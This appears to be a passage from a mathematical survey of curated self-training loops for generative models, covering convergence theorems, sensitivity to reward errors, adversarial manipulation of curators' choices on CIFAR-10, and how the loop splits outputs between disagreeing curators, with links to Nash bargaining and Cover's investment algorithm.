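Zhao and colleagues prove convergence under the same condition on α. Their Theorem 4.6 states that if α > (K − 1)/K, the loop has exactly one fixed point p*, and from any initial model

d(pₜ, p*) ≤ (K(1 − α))ᵗ · d(p₀, p*),

where d is the total variation distance. The theorem does not require rewards to be bounded. It also means that, unlike the purely curated loop, this one forgets its initial model: the limit depends only on the reference, α and the curator.

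The proof compares two models p and q at distance d. One can draw a candidate from each so that the two candidates differ with probability d. Two pools of K candidates then differ in at least one place with probability at most K·d. If the pools are identical, the curator can make the same pick from both, so the distributions of picks are at most K·d apart. Mixing the same reference data into both then multiplies this distance by 1 − α. One round therefore multiplies the distance between the models by at most K(1 − α). If this factor is below 1, Banach's fixed-point theorem implies that repeated rounds lead every model to the same limit.

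For K = 2 and α = 0.6, the factor is 0.8. Starting from the reference, the theorem guarantees that the probability of A is within 0.001 of its limit after 17 rounds. The loop needs only seven, because near the limit each round multiplies the remaining distance by about 0.54. The factor K is a worst case, since selection multiplies a small difference between two models by nearly K only when they differ in how often they produce a rare output that beats almost everything else.

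That worst case can occur, so no theorem for all rewards, references and initial models can lower the threshold. Let K = 2 and α = 0.4, let the reference contain only B, and let e^r be 100 for A and 1 for B. A model that produces only B stays as it is. But if the initial model gives A any positive probability, the loop settles with A at 0.32, because each round multiplies A's probability by about 0.6 · 1.98 ≈ 1.19 while A is rare. The loop therefore has two fixed points, and which one it reaches depends on the initial model. The same happens for any α below (K − 1)/K if A's reward is high enough.

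This example works only if the reference never contains A. If there are only two reward levels and the reference contains both, the loop converges for every positive α and every K. Let a be the current probability of A. The next probability increases with a, but at a diminishing rate, because each additional A in a pool adds less to the chance that the curator picks an A. It is above 0 when a = 0 and below 1 when a = 1. Such a curve crosses the line "next value = a" exactly once, and the loop moves steadily towards that crossing. This justifies the table rows with α ≤ 1/2, which Theorem 4.6 does not cover for K = 2.

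This argument fails with three reward levels, because replacing a poor candidate in a pool with a mediocre one lowers the best candidate's chance of being picked. A model with better outputs overall can therefore yield fewer top-rated picks. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether the finite-K loop converges when α is (K − 1)/K or less.

Wei and colleagues close part of this gap. Their Lemma 3.7 treats the case in which the curator's preferences stay fixed. Let R again be the ratio of the largest to the smallest value of e^r. The lemma shows that one round changes the total variation distance between two models by a factor of at most

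(1 − α) · L, where L = 2R(2 + R).

(In the paper's notation, η is 1 − α and e^(2τ) is R, where τ measures how sharply the curator's choices depend on the reward.) L does not depend on K, so the lemma improves on Theorem 4.6 when K is larger than L. Since R is at least 1, L is at least 6, so the lemma never helps with pools of six or fewer candidates. In the running example, R is 3 and L is 30. With a hundred candidates, the lemma lowers the required reference share from 99 to about 96.7 percent.

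The lemma is of almost no use when preferences are strong. The main experiments of Wei and colleagues use τ = 5, which makes L about a billion, so the lemma would apply only if no more than about one sample in a billion were curated. They note that such constants are worst cases.

### Which model does the loop settle on?

For finite K there is no general formula for the limit, but in the large-K limit there is one. H is then e^(r(x))/c, where c is the average of e^r under the current model. A fixed point must satisfy

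p(x) = α · p_ref(x) + (1 − α) · p(x) · e^(r(x))/c,

and solving for p(x) gives

p*(x) = p_ref(x) · α / (1 − (1 − α) · e^(r(x))/c).

The number c is now the average of e^r under p* itself. The requirement that the probabilities sum to 1 determines c. In the example with α = 0.6, c is about 1.54, so A has probability 0.06/(1 − 1.2/1.54) ≈ 0.271 and B has 0.729. If ratings fluctuate, Zhao and colleagues replace e^(r(x)) with Q(x), the average of e^(rating) for output x. Wei and colleagues derive an equivalent formula for a fixed preference.

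The formula is easier to interpret as a geometric series:

p*(x) = p_ref(x) · α · [ 1 + (1 − α)e^(r(x))/c + ((1 − α)e^(r(x))/c)² + … ].

The first term is reference data that entered in the latest round. The second is data that entered one round earlier and has been selected once, the third is data that has been selected twice, and so on. In the example, 60 percent of the final model's probability comes from fresh reference data, 19 percent from data selected once, 7 percent from data selected twice and 4 percent from data selected three times. A makes up 10, 25, 50 and 75 percent of these groups respectively, the same percentages as in the first rounds of the purely curated loop. Older data therefore contains more A but makes up less of the final model. The final model is a mixture of all these groups, whereas KL-regularized RLHF produces a single exponential tilt.

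### Measuring distance by odds

To prove that the large-K loop reaches this limit, Zhao and colleagues use the Hilbert projective metric,

d_H(p, q) = log( max p(x)/q(x) ÷ min p(x)/q(x) ),

with the maximum and minimum over all outputs. In plain words, one takes every pair of outputs, compares the odds between them under p and under q, and finds the pair for which the two models disagree most. The distance is the logarithm of the factor by which those odds differ. In the example, the odds of A are 0.111 under the reference and 0.371 under the large-K limit. They differ by a factor of 3.34, so the distance is 1.21. It is zero only when the two models agree on all odds and are therefore the same.

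The Hilbert distance suits this loop because large-K selection leaves it unchanged. Selection multiplies the odds between two outputs by the same factor in every model, so if two models' odds differed by a factor of 3.34 before selection, they still do afterwards. Mixing the same reference data into both models then brings their odds closer together. More generally, Birkhoff's contraction theorem states that a linear map that keeps positive functions positive never increases the Hilbert distance. The large-K update is such a map followed by rescaling, which does not affect odds.

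The first step fails when the number of candidates, K, is finite. H then depends on the current model in a more complicated way, and selection can change the odds by different factors in two different models. The finite-K proof allows for any difference between two pools of candidates, so it requires more reference data as K grows, because larger pools have more chances to differ. When K is infinite, the proof can use an exact formula and requires hardly any reference data. Zhao and colleagues list the precise dependence on K as an open problem.

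By their Theorem 4.15, the Hilbert distance to p* never rises after the first round and tends to zero, which implies convergence in KL divergence and total variation. The theorem assumes that e^r lies between two positive constants, and that each output is at most a constant factor more likely under the initial model than under the reference. The second condition holds if the loop starts from the reference. If the reference gives the top level set positive probability, any α above zero is enough.

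The theorem gives no rate of convergence. If there are finitely many outputs and all of them occur in the reference, the linear map is a matrix with positive entries. The Perron-Frobenius theorem then implies that the distance to the limit eventually shrinks by a constant factor per round. In the example that factor is 0.505, so the distance roughly halves each round.

### What does the fixed point maximize?

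The large-K fixed point is also the solution of an optimization problem, as KL-regularized RLHF is. What follows is a direct derivation, and none of its steps comes from the papers by Ferbach, Zhao, Wei and their colleagues. The objective is

F(p) = (1 − α) · log E_p[e^r] − α · D(p_ref‖p).

If p(x) increases slightly, the first logarithm rises at the rate e^(r(x))/c, and −D(p_ref‖p) rises at the rate p_ref(x)/p(x). The probabilities must sum to 1, so at a maximum, shifting probability from one output to another must bring no gain. The combined rate is therefore the same number μ for every output:

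(1 − α) · e^(r(x))/c + α · p_ref(x)/p(x) = μ.

Multiplying by p(x) and summing over all outputs gives (1 − α) + α = μ, so μ = 1. What remains after the multiplication is

(1 − α) · p(x) · e^(r(x))/c + α · p_ref(x) = p(x),

which is the fixed-point equation of the loop. Both terms of F are concave in p, so a solution of this equation is a maximum and not merely a stationary point. The expectation-maximization argument for the purely curated loop carries over and shows that no round lowers F.

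The loop's objective, divided by 1 − α, resembles the RLHF objective with β = α/(1 − α). However, it uses the logarithm of the average of e^r instead of the average of r, and its KL divergence is KL(reference ‖ model) instead of KL(model ‖ reference). For α = 0.6, which corresponds to β = 1.5, RLHF raises A only to 0.188, while the loop raises it to 0.271.

The penalty's effect depends on the order of the arguments in the divergence. D(p_ref‖p) is infinite if the model gives zero probability to any output in the reference, so the loop keeps every reference output at no less than α times its reference probability. If A's reward were enormously higher than B's, the loop with α = 0.6 would still produce B 54 percent of the time, while RLHF would almost never produce it. This floor helps a developer who wants to preserve rare kinds of output, but it also preserves the worst outputs in the reference,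 including harmful or broken ones, however strongly the curator dislikes them.

RLHF penalizes the reverse divergence, D(p‖p_ref), which is infinite if the model produces anything the reference lacks but stays finite if the model drops outputs. In the loop, placing total probability a on outputs outside the reference adds only −log(1 − a) to D(p_ref‖p), or 0.69 when a = 0.5, if the rest of the model keeps its proportions. The mixed loop can therefore place much of its probability on outputs that the reference never produces.

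### When the reference never contains the best outputs

Suppose the reference contains only B, but the initial model sometimes produces A, with e^r equal to 3 and 1 as before. In the large-K limit, while A is rare, each round multiplies its probability by 3(1 − α). If α is above 2/3, this factor is below 1 and A's probability falls to zero. If α is smaller, A persists even though the reference doesn't contain it, and its probability settles at 1 − 1.5α. With α = 0.3, the model eventually produces A 55 percent of the time.

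The same thing can happen when the initial model is the reference. All it takes is that the reference contains outputs arbitrarily close to the highest reward but gives probability zero to the maximum itself. The formula for p* only makes sense if c is larger than (1 − α)e^(r*), because otherwise a denominator becomes zero or negative. As c falls towards this value, the total probability in the formula rises towards

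α · E_ref[ e^(r*) / (e^(r*) − e^r) ].

If this total is above 1, some c makes the probabilities sum to exactly 1, and the ordinary fixed point exists. Zhao and colleagues assume this. When the top level set has positive reference probability, the average is infinite, so any positive α works. If the total is below 1, the formula's probabilities sum to less than 1, and the remaining probability concentrates at the maximum.

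Suppose e^r ranges from 1 to 2 under the reference, with density 2(2 − e^r), so outputs become rarer as e^r approaches 2. The average in the formula is then 4, and the ordinary fixed point needs α above 1/4. With α = 0.1, the formula accounts for 40 percent of the probability, spread evenly over values of e^r from 1 to 2. The other 60 percent moves ever closer to the maximum. In the limit, the average of e^r is 0.4 · 1.5 + 0.6 · 2 = 1.8, which matches (1 − α)e^(r*).

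John Kingman described this behaviour in 1978, in a model of selection and mutation. In each generation, a fixed share of the population consists of mutants, whose fitness comes from a fixed distribution regardless of their parents. The rest are offspring of the previous generation, with each parent contributing in proportion to its fitness. This model is exactly the large-K update with mixing if fitness is e^r and the mutants are reference data. Kingman proved that the distribution of fitness converges. If mutation is frequent enough, the limit is the ordinary fixed point; otherwise, a positive share of the population accumulates at the highest fitness. His model tracks only fitness, so it does not determine how the accumulated share divides among different outputs with nearly the highest reward.

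Whether a pile-up occurs can depend on the number of dimensions. Suppose the reward has a smooth peak at a single best point, and the reference has positive density around it. Near the peak, e^(r*) − e^r grows with the square of the distance from it. The average of its inverse is infinite in one or two dimensions, so the ordinary fixed point exists for every positive α. In three or more dimensions the average is finite, and too small an α leads to a pile-up. Images have thousands of dimensions, and if nearly all reference images also have an e^r far below the maximum, the average can be barely above 1. Almost the entire curated share 1 − α then gathers around the best image.

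A small candidate pool can prevent this pile-up. When the share of reference data, α, is above (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of candidates, no output's probability ever exceeds M times its reference probability, by the proof of Theorem 2.4. A region with almost no reference probability can therefore never hold much of the model's probability. With four candidates, a pile-up is impossible when more than three quarters of the data is reference data, however extreme the rewards.

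## How sensitive is the limit to errors in the reward?

When the loop trains only on curated outputs, a tiny error in the reward can make it converge to different outputs. Suppose a model has two outputs, A with reward 1.00 and B with reward 0.99. The loop converges to A. If a reward model underrates A and overrates B by 0.01 each, the two rewards swap and the loop converges to B. The two limits have no output in common, so their total variation distance is 1. This happens for any number of candidates K and any initial proportions, as long as the initial model produces both outputs.

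Zhao and colleagues prove the general version in their Theorem 5.2. Let η be the largest error in any output's reward. Suppose the initial model gives positive probability to near-best outputs, meaning those whose reward is below the maximum by no more than η. Then some error of size η moves the limit a total variation distance of 1 from the original. The proof constructs an error that lowers the reward of every output in the top level set by η and raises the reward of every near-best output to the old maximum. The near-best outputs then form the new top level set, which shares no outputs with the old one.

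The instability under arbitrarily small errors that Zhao and colleagues describe requires outputs whose rewards are arbitrarily close to the maximum without reaching it. The experiment with eight bell curves meets this condition if the reward falls off continuously outside the region of equally rated points. A tiny error could then move the limit from that region to a thin ring around it. If the best output's reward exceeds all others by more than 2η, errors of size η can't change which output is best, because they lower its reward by at most η and raise any other by at most η. In the example with A and B, errors below 0.005 leave the limit unchanged.

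The limit is more sensitive to errors when images tie exactly for the highest reward. If a thousand images tie and start out equally likely, an error that raises one image's reward by a millionth makes the limit put all its probability on that image, and its total variation distance from the correct limit is 0.999.

### What does the jump cost?

An output that maximizes the wrong reward has a true reward at most 2η below the maximum, because the error in each output's reward is at most η. The loss in true reward can therefore be small even when the total variation distance is 1. In the example, converging to B instead of A lowers the true reward by 0.01.

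Total variation distance also ignores how similar two outputs are. If a curator's favourite point on a line is 2.01 instead of 2, the loop concentrates around 2.01, and the two limits share no point even though their outputs are almost the same. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) finds a similar gradual effect in linear regression, where a verifier filters the synthetic data before each retraining and the estimate drifts towards the verifier's "knowledge center". A slightly biased verifier improves accuracy at first by reducing variance, but the gains later level off or reverse.

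The jump is more serious when A and B differ in ways the reward doesn't measure. For example, two images with nearly equal rewards may show different subjects, and an error too small to notice then determines which subject the model ends up producing.

### How long does an error take to matter?

Theorem 5.2 concerns only the limit. A bound for finite times is not part of the theorem, but in the large-K limit it follows directly from the formula for pₜ. If the error changes the reward of x by Δ(x), the model after t rounds is

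pₜ(x) · e^(t·Δ(x)) / E[e^(t·Δ)], with the average taken under pₜ.

Since Δ lies between −η and η, the exponential in the numerator and the average in the denominator both lie between e^(−ηt) and e^(ηt). The error therefore changes any output's probability by a factor of at most e^(2ηt). This is consistent with a lemma that Zhao and colleagues use for the mixed loop, by which one round adds at most 2η to the Hilbert distance between the loops with and without the error.

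The odds between any two outputs also change by at most e^(2ηt), which limits the total variation distance to

(e^(ηt) − 1) / (e^(ηt) + 1).

The example with A and B reaches this bound exactly if both outputs start at probability one half:

| Rounds | Probability of A, correct reward | Probability of A, wrong reward | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.525 | 0.475 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 0.622 | 0.378 | 0.24 |
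| 100 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.46 |
| 200 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.76 |
| 460 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.98 |

With a gap of 0.01, it takes log(100)/0.01 ≈ 460 rounds to turn even odds into 100 to 1, or about 920 if the curator chooses from pairs. A developer who stops after ten rounds would hardly notice an error of this size.

Large errors act much faster. Suppose the reward model correctly scores ordinary outputs as 1, but one output in a million is defective and scores 2 when its true reward is 0. In the large-K limit, defective outputs make up less than 1 percent of all outputs after nine rounds and more than 99 percent after nineteen. Over those nineteen rounds, the measured average reward rises from about 1 to almost 2, while the true average falls from about 1 to almost 0.

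In KL-regularized RLHF, 1/β takes the place of t, so a reward error of size η changes any probability under the optimum by a factor of at most e^(2η/β). This bound is constant for a fixed β, whereas in the purely curated loop it grows with every round.

### How much does reference data help?

With enough reference data, a small error in the reward has only a small effect, however long the loop runs. Theorem 5.3 of Zhao and colleagues states that if the reference share α is above (K − 1)/K, the models with and without the error differ in total variation by at most

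ηρ / (4(1 − ρ)), with ρ = K(1 − α),

in every round and in the limit. As in their convergence theorem for this loop, any random fluctuations in the curator's ratings must have the same distribution for every output. For K = 2 and α = 0.6, ρ is 0.8 and the bound is exactly η.

The proof first considers a single round. An error of size η changes the selection weight H of any output by at most Kη/2, so it moves the distribution of the curator's picks by at most Kη/4 in total variation. Mixing in reference data multiplies this by 1 − α, which gives ρη/4. The next round adds another shift of at most this size, but also multiplies the existing difference by at most ρ. The total therefore never exceeds

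(ρη/4) · (1 + ρ + ρ² + …) = ηρ / (4(1 − ρ)).

If the reference contains A and B equally often, the mixed loop with K = 2 and α = 0.6 gives A a final probability of 0.5008 under the correct reward and 0.4992 under the wrong one. The distance between the two limits is about 0.0017, well within the bound of 0.01. Without reference data, the distance would be 1.

The bound weakens quickly as α approaches its threshold, reaching about 12η for K = 2 and α = 0.51. It is also of little use for large errors, because two loops with the same reference share can never differ by more than 1 − α in total variation. With α = 0.6, they can differ by at most 0.4, so the theorem adds nothing once η exceeds 0.4.

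Theorem 5.4 shows that, in the large-K limit, the largest difference over all rounds tends to zero as η does, but it gives no rate. The theorem requires the reference share α to be large enough for the ordinary fixed point to exist under every reward within some fixed distance of the true one. If the reference gives the top level set positive probability, any positive α meets this condition when the errors are small enough.

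Any positive α may be enough for stability in this sense, but a small α leaves the loop highly sensitive to errors in the reward. In the example with even reference proportions, the error of 0.01 moves the large-K limit by 0.003 when α = 0.6, by 0.045 when α = 0.1 and by 0.41 when α = 0.01. With less reference data, more of the training set has gone through many rounds of selection, each affected by the error.

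### A narrow definition of "superalignment"

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the mixed loop achieves "superalignment", a term that usually refers to the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Their formal definition has two much more modest conditions:

1. From the first round on, the average of e^r stays above its initial value by some fixed positive amount.
2. As η tends to zero, the largest total variation distance between the loops with and without the error, over all rounds and the limit, also tends to zero.

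The mixed loop satisfies both conditions under the assumptions of Theorems 5.3 and 5.4, if it starts from the reference and the reference leaves room for improvement. The purely curated loop satisfies the first condition but can fail the second, by Theorem 5.2.

The required improvement can be negligible. In the running example, where e^r is 3 for A and 1 for B, a loop with K = 2 and 99 percent reference data meets the definition even though it raises the probability of A only from 0.1 to about 0.1005. The second condition concerns only errors that shrink to zero, so it does not limit the harm from a reward model with a fixed, substantial error. Neither condition requires r to represent what people want.

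### Deliberate manipulation

The errors so far have been arbitrary changes to the reward that governs every pick. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Xiukun Wei and Xueru Zhang, 2025) covers errors that some users introduce on purpose. Wei and Zhang imagine a company that recruits people to make misleading choices on a rival's platform, so that the rival retrains its model on outputs its real users don't prefer.

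In their model, a fraction φ of the picks comes from malicious users, who follow Luce's rule with a reward r′ of their own. The remaining picks follow the true reward r. In the large-K limit, one round multiplies the probability of x by

(1 − φ) · e^(r(x))/E[e^r] + φ · e^(r′(x))/E[e^(r′)].

Multiplying by e^r and averaging over the current model gives the exact change in the average of e^r:

(1 − φ) · Var(e^r)/E[e^r] + φ · Cov(e^r, e^(r′))/E[e^(r′)].

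The first term is the gain from honest picks, and it is never negative. The second depends on a covariance, which measures whether malicious users tend to favour outputs that honest users also like. The true reward can fall only if this covariance is negative, and even then it rises as long as the first term is larger in magnitude than the second.

Suppose the malicious users in the running example have the opposite preferences, r′ = −r. When A has probability 0.1, the average of e^r rises unless more than 70 percent of the picks are malicious. When A has probability 0.9, 30 percent is enough to stop the rise, and the threshold falls to 25 percent as A's probability approaches 1. At that stage honest users can improve little, but malicious users can still pick B whenever it appears among the candidates. A loop can therefore improve for many rounds despite the malicious picks and then stall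 below the maximum.

Wei and Zhang use the same covariance as their criterion for finite K, but their printed lower bound on the gain is too high when the covariance is positive. For example, if half the picks in the running example come from "malicious" users who in fact share the honest users' taste, the bound for K = 2 gives a first-round gain of at least 0.12, but the actual gain is 0.09.

The paper's further claim, that the reward converges to its maximum if the covariance is never negative, does not hold in general either. It can fail when malicious users agree with everyone else about poor outputs and suppress only the best one. In one example, three outputs have e^r equal to 1, 3 and 3.1, and the initial model produces the middle one 98 percent of the time and the others 1 percent each. Half the picks come from malicious users whose e^(r′) is 0.9, 1 and 0.01 for these outputs. In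 the large-K limit, the covariance stays positive and the average of e^r rises in every round, but the best output disappears and the average converges to 3 instead of 3.1.

### Experiments on CIFAR-10

Wei and Zhang tested manipulation on an image generator retrained on CIFAR-10. They defined the true reward by class, from 10 for airplanes down to 1 for trucks, and used a classifier with about 93 percent accuracy to assign the classes. In each round, the generator produced 50,000 images, of which 25,000 went into the next training set. The manipulation altered 20 percent of the pairwise comparisons between images, either at random or in a targeted way.

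With honest comparisons, airplanes became more common and the average reward rose steadily. With targeted manipulation, the reward fell over the rounds, and the generator ended up producing mostly horses, ships and trucks, the three lowest-rated classes. (The last of these appears as "frogs" in the paper's text, but it is trucks in the paper's list of classes.) With random changes, the reward rose slightly and then fluctuated in one run, kept rising in the later rounds in another, and gradually declined in a third.

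In a separate one-round experiment, the average reward was 6.36 with honest comparisons and between 5.47 and 5.65 under five versions of the targeted manipulation. A generator that produced all ten classes equally often would average 5.5. One round of manipulation removed most of the gain from curation but did not push the reward far below 5.5. The larger damage in the first experiment built up over repeated rounds.

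In the experiment, according to the paper's algorithm, a reward model fitted to the altered comparisons selected all the curated images, so the manipulation affected every pick. In the theoretical model, if 20 percent of users are malicious, the other 80 percent of picks still follow the true reward. The results therefore do not show that such a minority can reverse the loop there. The experiment is more relevant to developers who train a reward model on user comparisons than to those who retrain directly on the images users choose.

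The sample images remained recognisable throughout, so checking image quality alone would probably not have revealed the change. Results on CIFAR-100, a dataset with a hundred classes, showed a pattern similar to the one for targeted manipulation.

Adding real images moved the class proportions back towards those of the real data, but not towards the classes users preferred. Wei and Zhang conclude that a limited amount of real data does not defend against manipulation. They report only class proportions for this experiment, so it is unclear how much of the lost reward the real data restored. In theory, if half of each training set is real data with equal class proportions and the fit is exact, the average reward cannot fall below 0.5 · 5.5 + 0.5 · 1 = 3.25, whatever the curators do. Without real data, it could fall to 1.

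The paper also gives a lower bound on the average of e^r for the mixed loop, but this bound cannot be right as printed, because adding a constant to every malicious rating changes the bound without changing any of the picks. Even if a corrected bound fell below the starting reward, that would not prove that the reward falls.

Wei and Zhang point out that when users come from several groups, using outlier detection to filter out suspicious choices may also discard the genuine preferences of minorities.

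## What if curators disagree?

Whether disagreement preserves variety depends on how the loop combines the curators' tastes, which is why two papers reach opposite conclusions. Zhao and colleagues analyse a loop in which a different, randomly chosen curator rates each candidate, and find that one kind of output still takes over. Falahati and colleagues find that the favourites of several curators can survive when one randomly chosen curator judges the whole pool.

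### One curator per candidate, or one per pool?

In the model of Zhao and colleagues, candidate number k receives the rating r(x) + ε_k(x), where the noise ε_k is independent from one candidate to the next. The noise stands both for a person's inconsistency and for differences in taste between people. In the large-K limit, Q(x), the average of e^(rating), replaces e^(r(x)) in the selection weight:

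H(x) = Q(x) / E[Q], with the average taken under pₜ.

The outputs with the highest Q therefore take everything.

Falahati and colleagues instead draw one of two rewards for each pick, r₁ with probability q and r₂ with probability 1 − q, and apply it to all K candidates. The large-K weight is then

H(x) = q · e^(r₁(x))/E[e^(r₁)] + (1 − q) · e^(r₂(x))/E[e^(r₂)].

Here each curator's ratings have their own denominator. In the first formula, the loop averages the ratings and divides once.

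Suppose e^r is 3 for A and 1 for B under curator 1, and the reverse under curator 2. Curator 1 chooses 60 percent of the time. With one curator per candidate, Q is 0.6 · 3 + 0.4 · 1 = 2.2 for A and 0.6 · 1 + 0.4 · 3 = 1.8 for B. The odds of A over B therefore grow by a factor of 2.2/1.8 ≈ 1.22 every round, and B's share tends to zero.

With one curator per pool, let a be the probability of A. The average of e^r is 1 + 2a for curator 1 and 3 − 2a for curator 2, so A's selection weight is

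H(A) = 3q/(1 + 2a) + (1 − q)/(3 − 2a).

Setting the weights of A and B equal gives a = 2q − ½. For q = 0.6, A's share settles at 0.7 and B's at 0.3, whatever their initial proportions, as long as both were present at the start.

| Curator 1 chooses | Final probability of A, one curator per pool | Final probability of A, one curator per candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | unchanged from the start |
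| 55% | 0.6 | 1 |
| 60% | 0.7 | 1 |
| 70% | 0.9 | 1 |
| 75% or more | 1 | 1 |

B survives because its weight rises as it becomes rare. When B has almost vanished, curator 2 sees pools made up almost entirely of A and favors a single B by 3 to 1. Curator 1 disfavors B by the same factor. B's weight is therefore close to 0.6 · ⅓ + 0.4 · 3 = 1.4, and it recovers. If curator 1's share is 75 percent, the two effects cancel, and above that B dies out. With one curator per candidate, B's weight when rare is 1.8/2.2 ≈ 0.82, because every rating is divided by the same average, whichever curator gave it.

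The separate denominators also stop generous curators from dominating. If curator 2 multiplied every e^r by ten, the second formula would give the same result. In the first, Q would become 5.8 for A and 12.6 for B, so the minority's favourite would win.

Falahati and colleagues describe the noise in the earlier model as a perturbation around one shared preference. That description is too narrow for the large-K results, where Zhao and colleagues let the noise have a different distribution for each output, which is enough to represent two groups with opposite tastes. The papers differ in whether chance picks one curator for the whole pool or a separate one for each output. A Midjourney user sees all four images and chooses one, which fits the model with one curator per pool. A company that has a different worker score each image and then samples according to the scores is closer to the model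 with one curator per output.

Fitting a single reward model to everybody's comparisons also removes the protection for B. In the example, A wins 0.6 · 0.75 + 0.4 · 0.25 = 55 percent of contests. A Bradley-Terry fit therefore makes e^r for A 0.55/0.45 ≈ 1.22 times as large as for B, the same ratio as with one curator per candidate. A loop that uses this reward model converges to A alone.

### How large a share does each preference keep?

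Falahati and colleagues prove their results for the large-K limit and general outputs, not just two. They call an output near-optimal for a curator if its reward is within ε of that curator's maximum, and they make three main assumptions besides bounded rewards:

1. The two near-optimal regions do not overlap, and the initial model gives both of them positive probability.
2. In every round, each output outside both regions has a selection weight of at most some ρ below 1.
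3. Each curator rates the other's region clearly lower than their own. In region 2, r₁ is at least Δ₁ − ε below its maximum, and in region 1, r₂ is at least Δ₂ − ε below its maximum.

The second assumption makes the total probability outside the regions shrink by at least a factor of ρ per round, so it tends to zero. This assumption is demanding because the weights depend on the current model. If the initial model is poor, mediocre outputs are good by comparison, and their weights can exceed 1 for several rounds. The probability still tends to zero if the condition holds only from some later round onwards.

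The third assumption limits what Falahati and colleagues call leakage, the help that a curator gives to the other's favourites. They measure it by

κ₁ = e^(−(Δ₁ − 2ε)) and κ₂ = e^(−(Δ₂ − 2ε)),

which are close to zero when tastes differ sharply. If the probability of region 1 converges to a limit a strictly between 0 and 1, and both κ's are below 1, that limit satisfies

(q − κ₁)/(1 − κ₁) ≤ a ≤ q/(1 − κ₂).

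The lower bound comes from curator 1's picks alone. Once the outside probability has vanished, at least a share a/(a + κ₁(1 − a)) of those picks falls in region 1. Therefore a ≥ q · a/(a + κ₁(1 − a)), and dividing by a gives the bound. The same argument for curator 2 gives the upper bound. Both bounds approach q as leakage vanishes.

Convergence is an assumption in that lemma. A further one shows that, even if a keeps moving, it eventually stays away from both 0 and 1 whenever

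κ₁ < q < 1 − κ₂.

Every limit of the loop then keeps some probability on both regions. Each curator's reward variance also stays positive, with a lower bound of a(1 − a)(Δᵢ − 2ε)², because the limit mixes outputs the curator likes with outputs the curator doesn't.

In the example with A and B, ε can be zero and both κ values are 1/3. For q = 0.6, the theorem places A between 0.4 and 0.9, and the actual value is 0.7. The theorem guarantees that both outputs survive for q between 1/3 and 2/3, but they actually survive for any q between 1/4 and 3/4.

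For two outputs the fixed-point equation has an exact solution,

a = q/(1 − κ₂) − (1 − q) · κ₁/(1 − κ₁),

as long as this lies between 0 and 1. Each of the two bounds is therefore attained when only one curator's preferences leak. With equal leakage κ on both sides, the formula becomes

a − ½ = (q − ½) · (1 + κ)/(1 − κ).

The loop exaggerates majorities, and does so much more when curators disagree mildly than when they disagree sharply. If each curator prefers their favourite by 3 to 1, the loop doubles the majority's lead over one half. At 1.5 to 1, it multiplies that lead by five, so making 60 percent of the choices is enough for one curator to eliminate the other's favourite.

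### Does the loop reach a fair bargain?

Falahati and colleagues connect the limit with the Nash bargaining solution, a rule from game theory for dividing the gains from an agreement. Each party's gain is its utility minus the utility it would get without one. The weighted version selects the outcome that maximizes the product of the gains, each raised to the power of that party's bargaining weight.

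They take one fixed distribution P₁ on region 1 and another, P₂, on region 2, and consider the mixtures αP₁ + (1 − α)P₂. A curator's utility is the average reward, and the no-agreement point is the average reward from the other curator's distribution. Curator 1's gain is then proportional to α and curator 2's to 1 − α, so the product is proportional to

α^q · (1 − α)^(1−q).

Its logarithm has slope q/α − (1 − q)/(1 − α), which is zero only at α = q. If leakage vanishes and each reward is constant within each region, the loop converges to this mixture.

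The bargaining result does not depend on the loop. It holds for any two rewards, provided each curator prefers their own distribution, and the answer is always q because of how the no-agreement points are chosen. With leakage, the loop generally does not reach q. In the example, the bargain gives A 0.6, while the loop gives it 0.7. The set of possible agreements is also narrow, since it excludes any output that both curators find acceptable.

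### Cover's algorithm for investors

A more general result follows from an algorithm that the information theorist Thomas Cover published in 1984. An investor divides wealth among several stocks and wants to maximize the expected logarithm of its growth. *An Algorithm for Maximizing Expected Log Investment Return* multiplies the fraction bᵢ held in each stock by

E[ Xᵢ / (b₁X₁ + … + b_mX_m) ],

where Xᵢ is the stock's return, and repeats. As *Variance Reduction Methods for Dirichlet Expectations* (2026) restates the theorem, the expected log return rises to its maximum if every initial fraction is positive.

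For finitely many outputs, the large-K loop with one curator per pool is exactly this algorithm. Outputs are the stocks, probabilities are the fractions, and the state of the market is the identity of the curator, which is i with probability qᵢ. The return of stock x in state i is e^(rᵢ(x)). The denominator is then curator i's average of e^(rᵢ) under the current model, and the multiplier is the selection weight H(x). Cover's theorem therefore shows that the loop drives

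G(p) = q₁ · log E_p[e^(r₁)] + … + q_M · log E_p[e^(r_M)]

to its maximum, for any number of curators M. For a single curator, this is the objective from the expectation-maximization argument.

Convergence of G leaves open whether the model itself settles. According to *The Generalized Multiplicative Gradient Method for A Class of Convex Optimization Problems* (2022), Csiszár and Tusnády showed that it does. A short argument gives both results. Let p̂ maximize G. Every output that p̂ produces has a selection weight of exactly 1 under p̂, since otherwise shifting probability between outputs would raise G. For such an output, the fractions qᵢe^(rᵢ(x))/E_p̂[e^(rᵢ)] therefore add up to 1 over the curators. Its weight in round t is the average, with these fractions as weights, of

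E_p̂[e^(rᵢ)] / E_pₜ[e^(rᵢ)].

Applying Jensen's inequality and averaging over the outputs of p̂, which turns the fractions back into qᵢ, gives

D(p̂‖pₜ) − D(p̂‖pₜ₊₁) ≥ G(p̂) − G(pₜ).

The left-hand sides add up to at most D(p̂‖p₀), which is finite, so the shortfalls in G tend to zero. Since there are finitely many outputs, some subsequence of the models converges, and its limit also maximizes G. If we take this limit as p̂, the divergence D(p̂‖pₜ) never rises and tends to zero along the subsequence, so it tends to zero for the whole sequence.

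Because G never falls, the same inequality implies that G's shortfall after t rounds is at most D(p̂‖p₀)/(t + 1). *The Generalized Multiplicative Gradient Method* has a bound of the same form, with the logarithm of the number of stocks in the numerator.

Falahati and colleagues do not use this result, which requires finitely many outputs and the large-K limit but none of their assumptions about separate regions, leakage or decay. It also improves on their bargaining interpretation. Maximizing G is the same as maximizing the product of the averages E_p[e^(rᵢ)], each raised to the power qᵢ. This is a weighted Nash product over all distributions the initial model can reach, with e^r as the utility and zero as the no-agreement point. The loop therefore always reaches the Nash bargain for utility e^r, though not the one for utility r.

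Reference data fit the same scheme because each reference item acts like a curator who accepts only that item and gives every other output an e^r of zero. If these curators choose a share α of the time, G equals the objective F of the mixed loop up to a constant, so the convergence proof also covers disagreeing curators combined with reference data.

### A compromise can displace both favourites

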